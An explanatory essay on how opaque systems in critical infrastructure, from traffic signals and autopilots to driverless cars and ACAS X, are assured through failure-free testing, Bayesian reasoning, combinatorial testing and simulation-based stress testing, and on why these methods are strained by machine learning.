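# How opaque decision systems in critical infrastructure are tested, monitored and backed up, and whether the methods work for machine learning

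## Which systems are black boxes, and to whom

In engineering, a black box is a system that people judge by its inputs and outputs because its internals are unavailable to them or too complex to follow. Modern infrastructure contains many such systems. Drivers obey a red light without knowing what the roadside controller has computed. Airline passengers know even less about the software that keeps the aircraft level, and anyone with a pension probably has money in markets where programs place many of the orders.

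Whether a system is a black box depends on who is looking at it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard glossary of the field by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, divides a system into components, each a system in its own right, and stops where an observer cannot make out any further structure or has no interest in it. A system can therefore be a black box to someone who is unable to examine its internal structure or to someone who has no need to. A pilot has no need to read the autopilot's code because other people have examined it, and is in a much better position than if no one could.

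### A traffic signal, an autopilot and a trading system

A road traffic signal controller decides which streams of traffic may move, and for how long. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* describes two basic modes, in which the controller either runs through a fixed cycle or responds to detectors that register waiting vehicles. A few settings determine the timing. Minimum green is the shortest time a green light may last, typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph. The FHWA warns that setting it too short risks more rear-end crashes. Maximum green is the longest a green light may last while other traffic is waiting.

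A wrong signal display can injure people, as it did in *Sandoval v. City of Colorado Springs* (Colorado Supreme Court, 2026). The collision happened in August 2019, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Springs may be sued for faulty intersection, state Supreme Court rules* (2026). Bernard Sandoval's signal was dark, so he stopped, assumed the junction was a four-way stop and drove on. The signal on the cross street was still working, and a driver with a green light hit his car and injured him.

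The manufacturer's programmers can read a signal controller's code. The city's traffic engineers usually work with its settings and log, and drivers see only the lamps. These views can differ widely, as in a July 2026 case covered by Denver7's *Traffic light malfunction at busy Denver intersection raises safety concerns among residents*. A resident reported that a busy junction had shown green on all sides on 25 July. The city checked the log and found a possible voltage problem dated 27 July. Neither needed to read the code to form an opinion, but one witness and one ambiguous log entry do not settle what the lights did.

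On many modern airliners, flight control computers turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces, while the autopilot issues its own commands to hold an altitude or follow a route. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and the two crashes that followed, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Engineers at the manufacturer and its suppliers can read the code of such systems, and the certifying authority can ask to inspect the code and its development records. Airlines and pilots generally have no access to either, so they rely on manuals, training and the aircraft's behaviour.

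An automated trading system decides what to buy or sell, at what price, in what quantity and when. When it goes wrong, it can buy high and sell low thousands of times before anyone notices, and its orders can move prices for everyone else in the market. The firm's developers can read the code, unless the firm bought the system from a vendor. The traders who supervise it may know its strategy but not its code. Exchanges see the orders as they arrive, and regulators can ask for records afterwards, but no authority certifies the code in advance the way aviation authorities approve an airliner.

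The people who build and certify autopilots understand them in great detail, even if the pilots who use them do not. Defenders of opaque AI often cite autopilots as a precedent. The investor Vijay Pande, for instance, in an essay on AI in medicine, compares the professionals who will manage AI systems to airline pilots who engage the autopilot to land in poor weather. The comparison holds for the pilots, but it doesn't show that society already trusts autopilots nobody understands.

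*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists with long experience of safety-critical software, outlines how engineers gain this understanding. They first describe the autopilot's surroundings, including the aerodynamics, the weather and the ways each sensor can fail. They state what the autopilot must do, search for circumstances in which doing it could cause harm, and add safety requirements to deal with them. They then specify how the software will work, write it, and check it against the specification. An autopilot is still hard to follow. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system complex when people find its operation or its failures difficult to comprehend without analytical methods, which implies that they can comprehend it with such methods.

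According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner accident has come from a failure to check the software against its specification, and every failure traces back to the requirements. The engineers knew what the code would do, but they had specified the wrong behaviour or overlooked a circumstance in which it would be dangerous. Their example is MCAS, whose design did not deal with the likelihood and hazards of a single sensor fault. Engineers can therefore understand the code without understanding how the aircraft, its crew and its surroundings work together.

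### Faults, failures and assurance

A fault is a defect in a system. A failure occurs when the system's behaviour departs from what people require of it. Suppose a detector under a side street jams and keeps registering a car that is not there. The jammed detector is the fault. It leaves a false value in the controller's memory, which engineers call an error. If the controller then holds the side street green all night while traffic waits on the main road, that is a failure. Many faults never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a fault may lie dormant until some input activates it, and that many errors never affect the system's outward behaviour.

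In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the term "system failure" for cases in which components that each meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. The disasters they list as wholly or partly system failures include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the banking collapse of 2008.

Engineers have two measures of how often a system fails. For a system in continuous use, such as an autopilot, they use the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If the rate is λ, the system will fail λ × T times on average in T hours of operation. For a system that acts only when needed, such as the emergency stop on a trading program, they use the probability of failure on demand. If that probability is p and traders need the stop d times a year, it will fail d × p times a year on average.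 With two demands a year and a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure, that is an average of one failure every fifty years.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify believing a system will fail no more often than a stated bound. Improving a system does not by itself establish such a bound. A developer may halve a program's mistakes and still have no grounds for saying how many remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby make this complaint about much of the work on more reliable AI. They propose a rough scale in which weak assurance supports a claim of about one failure in a thousand (10⁻³), modest assurance one in a million (10⁻⁶), and strong assurance one in a billion (10⁻⁹).

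### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation is the best-known case of a strong bound. The FAA revised its binding rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and the accompanying guidance limits how often a failure condition (a dangerous state caused by one or more failures) may occur, based on how severe its effects are.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
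| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The bottom row goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's history of the figure, the British Civil Aviation Authority reckoned in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. That left a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and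 gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The calculation rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number, but a quite different line of reasoning gives the same result. US rules require that no catastrophic failure condition be expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, or up to about 1.5 billion hours. To expect no such event in that time, the rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

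The figure applies to each failure condition separately. People often misread it as a claim about how seldom airliners crash, but the FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals. Manufacturers also cannot satisfy the rule with probability estimates alone, because the FAA requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, normally however unlikely the failure is estimated to be. The numbers suit hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts that wear out at a known rate. Software design errors are not caused by wear, and for complex systems the FAA relies instead on a disciplined development process that becomes more demanding as the consequences of failure get worse.

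Trading has no comparable figure. The harm is financial, and much of it falls first on the firm that runs the program. Trading can also be stopped, unlike an aircraft in flight. A firm can cancel its outstanding orders, and an exchange can halt the market. Stopping can still lose money, because the firm may be left holding shares it never meant to keep while their value changes, and completed trades generally stand. But where trading can be halted and the loss is financial, people can tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an airliner.

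The traffic signal falls somewhere between the two. A signal can go dark and drivers can follow the rules for an ordinary stop, but in Colorado Springs one went dark in only one direction. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed Sandoval's lawsuit against the city to proceed, reasoning that no traffic law covers a junction where one driver faces a dead signal and the other a working one. The partial shutdown was arguably more dangerous than a complete one, which would have left both drivers following the same rule.

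### Avoiding faults, tolerating them and limiting the damage

Engineers have three strategies for keeping failures rare or bearable, and most serious systems combine them. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first fault avoidance, which means building and checking the system so thoroughly that few or no faults remain. Aircraft software depends mainly on fault avoidance, which is why its developers have to understand the software so well.

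Fault tolerance means assuming that faults will be present and trying to keep them from turning into failures. For example, the FHWA recommends maximum green partly to guard against broken detectors, like the jammed one. Once the limit runs out and other traffic is waiting, the controller ends the green phase whatever the detector reports. The detector is still broken, and drivers on the main road lose some time, but they do get their turn. Backup channels and monitors that watch a system while it runs apply the same idea on a larger scale. All of these methods need a clear statement of what counts as wrong, since a monitor cannot detect a violation of requirements that nobody wrote down.

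When a failure gets through, engineers can still limit its consequences. A train that stops when its signalling fails has failed safely, though its passengers are delayed. A trading halt does much the same for a market. After an unsafe failure, the remaining options are recovery and repair, such as changing a railway's signalling after a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby call this part resilience. They think it suits new technologies in uses where people can tolerate some failures and learn from them, but cannot be the main defence where the harm would be irreversible.

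### Why a trained model is opaque to its own developers

All of this developed around programs that people wrote, whereas a machine-learning model is produced by training. Its developers choose a general structure, usually a neural network, containing anything from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They then run a training procedure that feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the gap. After many repetitions, the network performs the task. The developers wrote the training procedure, but nobody has written down the rules the network follows.

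The developers of a large neural network can print out every parameter and repeat every step of the arithmetic, but the individual numbers mean nothing on their own. According to Scientific American, a programmer who reviewed all the parameters of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, would learn little, because what drives a decision is spread across billions of connections. If a traffic engineer raises a signal controller's minimum green from seven seconds to ten, anyone can say what will change at the junction, but no one can tell by looking at a parameter in a large network what will change if it goes from 0.07 to 0.10. No group of parameters is labelled with a function such as "hold altitude". Researchers can explain parts of what such networks do, but far less completely than an autopilot's developers can explain their system.

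This is why Bloomfield and Rushby think fault avoidance is infeasible, for now, as the main strategy for machine learning. They focus mostly on fault tolerance, which means surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers understand. They concede that these components are not always simple. A guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to perceive those vehicles, and the best available way to do that is with another trained model.

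Some researchers think the loss of understanding matters less than this suggests. They argue that anyone who can run a model on whatever inputs they choose can learn enough about its behaviour to decide when to rely on it, and that looking inside is useful but optional. This is quite convincing for a model that fails once in a hundred uses, because a few thousand trials will produce enough failures to estimate the rate. If a model failed only once in a billion hours, testing would produce no failures to count, and confidence would have to come from long periods of operation without failure.

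## What failure-free testing can prove

Take a system that acts only on demand, and suppose that each demand fails with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. One demand passes with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad system is therefore unlikely to survive a long run of tests. A tester who wants to claim that p lies below some bound chooses a small risk α of accepting a bad system, and runs enough demands that a system exactly at the bound would pass them all with probability α. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives

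n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The tester's confidence is 1 − α. For a claim of one failure in a thousand demands at 99% confidence, p is 0.001, α is 0.01 and n is 4,603. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, rounds this to 4,600 and notes that a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many demands, or 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

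When p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p at 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p at 99%. The same approximation works for systems in continuous use, with hours in place of demands. To claim a rate of one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of running a single unit, or about twice the total hours that all aircraft of one type fly in their lifetimes.

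Reliability is much easier to demonstrate for systems that act only on demand. To show with 99% confidence that the trading program's emergency stop fails on fewer than one in a hundred demands, the firm needs 459 passes with no failures. Collecting them from real emergencies would take about 230 years at two a year, but the firm can rehearse emergencies in a test environment and may finish within days.

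If the possible inputs are few enough, testers can try them all and need no statistics. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test rig that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine can try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags, about 134 million cases, within a day. Testers can't do this for a model that reads camera images, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 8-bit greyscale images of even ten by ten pixels.

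### What a clean record predicts

A confidence of 99% means that the test had a 99% chance of exposing a system right at the bound. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 99% chance of being good, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Suppose a buyer tests 1,001 products, of which one is good and 1,000 are just on the wrong side of the bound. About ten of the bad ones will pass along with the good one, so a product that passed has roughly a one in eleven chance of being good.

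Without prior information, a tester can make only a weak prediction from failure-free running. Littlewood reports a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993, that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. One way to derive it is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. The chance of a further s hours without failure is then t ÷ (t + s), which is one half when s equals t. For a period ten times as long as the test, the chance falls to one in eleven. To be 99% sure that the system will run for the next year without failing, a tester would need to have seen it run for 99 years without failing.

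### Testing many copies, and learning from debugging

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. This is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. The paper calculates how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

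| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate well.

Running the tests faster than real time helps if the system receives few inputs. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 1.3 years for the same one-in-a-billion requirement. With ten inputs a second, the wait is over a million years. Flight control software handles inputs at about that rate or faster, and testers cannot lower the rate. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually need more computing per input, and that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

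Debugging is another source of evidence. Testers run a program until it fails, programmers repair the fault, and the cycle repeats, usually with longer and longer gaps between failures. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those gaps and extends it to estimate how reliable the latest version is, so the estimate also draws on experience with earlier versions.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Flight control software that takes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs,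 the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in real projects. In one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th, a less than fourfold improvement that took almost twelve times as much testing. Testing tends to uncover the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. In data from IBM systems, about a third of faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years.

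His more basic objection, for safety-critical systems, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the record from before the repair contains no evidence about whether it did. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the last change. Using several separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem either, because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

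### When the calculation is valid

Even when it is feasible to run enough tests, the formula holds only if testers draw the inputs at random from the operational profile. Sizewell B's software went through intensive tests before the plant was licensed, but they did not represent real demands statistically, so nobody could calculate a failure probability directly from the results. Experts weighed the results together with other evidence and settled on one failure in a thousand demands. The original requirement had been one in ten thousand, but the weaker figure proved sufficient when engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

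Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the inputs in the test record and those in future use must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a special combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records will probably leave this mode out, and the buyer may not know that it exists. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail, despite an excellent record.

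They also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly. A million hours of testing with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence.

Each test must also be independent of the ones before it. A protection system that returns to the same starting state after every demand can meet this condition, but an operating system generally cannot, because its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started up. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer who cites 100 million failure-free hours with an operating system as proof of its reliability. They reply that this would hold only if exactly the same sequences of inputs occurred again with the same timing, and they cannot see how anyone would show that. Machine learning has a similar problem.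 A car's camera may record thirty pictures of the same pedestrian in a second, and a model that handles them all correctly has done something closer to passing one test than thirty.

The test oracle, whatever decides if each output was correct, has to catch every failure. Missing one failure in ten at random matters little, since the true failure rate is then only about a ninth higher than the apparent one. Missing a whole type of failure is more serious, because no amount of further testing will expose it. An oracle that checks software only against its specification would have missed the fault in MCAS, where the specification itself was wrong. For a trained model there is often no specification to check against, so people have to judge the correct answer themselves, such as what a camera was looking at.

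The statistics from failure-free testing hold only if the system stays the same and the future resembles the past. If a fault appears only after 1,000 hours of continuous running, ten thousand units that each run for 300 hours will accumulate 3 million failure-free hours without revealing it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this kind of gradual build-up, along with software updates and security. Attackers are a particular problem for the statistics because they deliberately look for the rare input that makes a system fail.

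### Adding prior confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing alone cannot support the strongest claims, but they argue that engineers seldom start from complete ignorance. If engineers have studied the design closely, they have reasons to think it contains few or no faults, and they can combine that confidence with the test results using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

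Let θ be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the software has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t+s))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)].

Because λ is unknown, the analyst uses the value that gives the lowest chance of running without failure, which makes the method conservative. If θ is 95%, the chance of running for another t hours without failure is at least 98.7%, compared with 50% for someone who starts with no prior knowledge. For another 10t hours, the chance is at least 96%, compared with 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with 95% prior confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely.

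Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' confidence before the test. If they are 95% sure that software has no faults, they must already think it at least 95% likely to run for ever without failing. Testing adds to this by making it less likely that the software contains faults that show up quickly. If the engineers were only 50% sure to begin with, the chance of another 10t hours without failure could be as low as 60%. The result therefore depends on whether their initial confidence is justified, and Littlewood is sceptical. He points out that there is little data on how reliable software from any given development process turns out to be, and that even good data would only describe the average product.

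Bootstrapping reduces the testing further. An aircraft type needs assurance for about 10⁹ hours over its whole working life, but the few aircraft flying in the first year might total only 10⁵ hours. Given the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing would cover that year, and ten units can complete them in six weeks. The first year's flying then serves as evidence for the next year, when there are more aircraft, and so on.

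The safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience. The even-odds rule shows why. If a fleet doubles its total hours every year and nobody has prior grounds for confidence, the chance of a failure is about one half each year, however many failure-free years came before. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence, but he is right that early users bear more risk. First-year passengers rely on evidence from 10⁵ hours, which is far too little to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

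Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the evidence at every stage is strong enough to make the risk tolerable, and the estimated risk falls with experience. That is reasonable if the first year's claim would be acceptable by itself, but expecting better evidence later wouldn't justify releasing a system with a poor initial case.

This approach is hard to apply to trained models. The developers of a network that recognises pedestrians know it will misread some images, so θ, their confidence that it has no faults, is zero, and the worst-case formula gives no assurance. They would have to argue for something weaker, such as a low rate of dangerous mistakes, and much of their evidence for that comes from more testing.

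### Driverless cars

Driverless cars, which use trained models to perceive the road, have been a test case for this arithmetic for a decade. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

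A fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive far more miles to estimate its death rate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before releasing them to the public.

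By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel and had published a comparison with human drivers in the same cities. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

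Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. A count of 180 has a margin of error of around 15%, so chance can't explain the gap. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would produce nearly nine such crashes, that is still far below 58.

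An acceptable death rate is harder to establish because deaths are rarer. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could establish an acceptable injury rate by driving a few million miles without one. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles at the national rate, and an equally dangerous fleet would record one or none about a fifth of the time. A single death also raises the distance needed for Kalra and Paddock's basic claim from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

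Matching human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a target of one death per billion miles, about ten times better, and think public opinion might demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than people. Showing that cars meet the tenfold target would take three billion miles without a death, eleven times the distance Waymo has covered.

Outside researchers have found similar results on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than with human drivers. The researchers first had to make the records comparable, because driverless car companies report minor scrapes that human drivers don't. They judged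 that only 22% of the 736 crashes reported by all companies would have been reported to police if a human had been driving. The estimate for Waymo is based on 64 crashes, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult on the road. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes its cars look less safe than they are. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on Tucson.com, reports a similar crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off.

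Another counting rule favours Waymo. Its comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records don't list untouched vehicles for human drivers. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong route onto one and stopped in a lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would not count a crash like that against a Waymo or a human driver who caused it without being hit.

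The results apply only to the conditions in which they were collected. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary city streets, mostly in places without snow, and leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles there. The comparison therefore could not show whether the cars were safe around freeway roadworks, where repeated mistakes led California to bar them from freeways in November 2026.

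Constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles, according to Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and spoke to Sataua (2026) for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo replies on its website that vehicle safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It uses a separate assessment to decide whether each new release is safe enough.

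Pooling data across software releases is a fair way to find out whether the service as a whole has prevented injuries. It offers less assurance about the current software, which may be better or worse than the average of its predecessors. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a release might cover 10 million miles in a few weeks. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough to tell whether the new release is much safer than they are. They would have about two crashes with a serious injury or death, and the expected number of deaths would be about 0.1. A release several times deadlier than a human driver could easily cover the same distance without killing anyone.

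## Searching for the inputs that cause failure

Testers who want to find faults choose the inputs most likely to cause failure. Random inputs from the operational profile, which testers use to estimate a failure rate, mostly cover ordinary situations that the system almost certainly handles. Suppose a signal controller fails only when fire engines approach from two directions within the same second. Random traffic might take decades to reveal the fault, but a tester who thinks of the situation can reveal it in an afternoon. Like the intensive tests of Sizewell B's software before licensing, these tests don't give a failure rate, and a hundred passes may only mean that the tester tried the wrong inputs.

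### Requirements, boundaries and combinations

The most basic method is to write at least one test for each written requirement and work out the correct result from the requirement itself. If a signal controller must keep the main road green for at least ten seconds, a tester can register a car on the side street after three seconds and check that the main road stays green. Large specifications need more tests than people can easily write by hand. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) presents a tool for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The tool works backwards from a chosen outcome to the inputs that produce it, which helps to generate tests of whether an implementation matches the specification.

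Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, so testers try values at each limit and just either side of it. If the controller may end the green light once it has lasted at least ten seconds, they try 9.9, 10 and 10.1. If the programmer wrote "more than ten" instead of "at least ten", the mistake shows up only at exactly ten.

Some failures occur only when several conditions are met at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. NIST's researchers examined failures in real software and found that most involved very few conditions. In a NASA database application, a single input value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. NIST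 has never seen a failure that needed a combination of more than six values.

A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests can cover every combination of any three settings. There are 120 ways to pick three settings out of ten, and each trio has eight possible combinations, which makes 960 cases. Each test fixes all ten settings, so it covers 120 of those cases. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of inputs but steeply with the number of values each can take, so testers can handle hundreds of inputs if they limit each to about ten values.

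In *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun tried the method on part of TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X was designed to replace. The program had 12 inputs. They reduced each input to a few representative values, many of them on either side of a limit, such as 399 and 400. This left 230,400 possible combinations. They then tested 41 versions of the program with deliberate faults, although three of those versions were duplicates or harmless.

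| Every combination of | Tests | Faulty versions caught so far, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 156 | 20 |
| 3 inputs | 461 | 28 |
| 4 inputs | 1,450 | 34 |
| 5 inputs | 4,309 | 38 |

Checking thousands of answers by hand would have been impractical, so Kuhn and Okun wrote a formal model of the program that a computer could use to work out each correct answer. The method depends on having such a source of correct answers, called an oracle, and on testers picking the right inputs and values. Testers can check their choices by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because unreached code suggests that they overlooked a value. Still, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that the method is not guaranteed to find every defect.

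### Searching with a simulator

Combinatorial tests suit programs that take one set of inputs and return one answer. A car or an aircraft responds to a long sequence of events, and its own responses change what happens next. Even if only ten things could happen each second, a 30-second encounter could unfold in 10³⁰ ways. Engineers therefore simulate the encounter and use an optimiser, a program that searches for the best-scoring option, to choose which runs to try.

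Testers first define a failure, such as a car touching a pedestrian. They then score each run by how close it came to failing, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian steps out when the car is 40 metres away, and the car stops with four metres to spare. At 30 metres the margin is two metres, and at 25 it is half a metre. Random testing would record only three passes, but an optimiser uses the shrinking margin to choose the next run, tries 22 metres, and finds a collision. It can vary the pedestrian's speed, the weather and the errors in the car's sensors in the same way.

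*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims for such testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure may be of little use, because an optimiser can nearly always make an oncoming car swerve into the test car's path too late for any driver to avoid a collision. Searching for the most likely failure favours situations that engineers can expect to meet. But *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches of either kind tend to converge on a single failure, so they may miss others.

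### Turning a biased search into an estimate

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure in real use from tests that deliberately favour dangerous situations. Each run's weight is the probability of its situation in real use divided by the probability of that situation in the test. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at short range in one real trip in 10,000. The testers make this happen in one simulated trip in ten, so each of these trips has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. They simulate 1,000 trips, about 100 of which include the pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian in five. The estimated probability of a collision is

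5 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000005,

or one in 200,000 trips. Without the bias, the testers would have needed about a million simulated trips to see five collisions. Five is still a small number, but the same trick makes it cheap to collect more.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the testers favoured the wrong situations. Suppose the car also has a fault that causes a collision in one ordinary trip in 100,000. The true probability is then three times the estimate, but the 900 or so ordinary trips in the test have less than a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Correct weights also require knowing how often pedestrians really step out. If they do so in one trip in 1,000, the estimate for those collisions is ten times too low.

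### Stress-testing ACAS X

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It also sends a message to the other aircraft so that they don't both climb or both descend. TCAS had a good record, but the FAA expected it to produce far more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew, and developed ACAS X as its successor. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

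*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely ways in which ACAS X, then in development, could still fail. The FAA supplied prototypes as compiled programs, so the researchers could feed in data and read the advice but could not see the system's internal state. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

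They simulated two aircraft, both with ACAS X, in positions likely to lead to a conflict, using a statistical model based on US radar records. The simulated pilots manoeuvred at random until they received an instruction, then obeyed it after five seconds and any later instruction after three.

Because the researchers could not set the system's internal state directly, they controlled the simulator's random numbers. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same results. The search program chose a seed at each step, which determined what the pilots did next. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying a list of seeds, then try something different.

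At every step of a run, the program added the logarithm of the probability of what had just happened to the run's score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likely sequences of events scored better than unlikely ones. At the end, the program added a reward if the aircraft had nearly collided and otherwise subtracted the closest distance between them. It tried 2,000 runs for each starting position, concentrating on sequences that had scored well while leaving some runs for those it had rarely tried.

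The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found them from 25 of 100. The starting positions were already dangerous and the program was designed to make things worse, so these figures are not failure rates.

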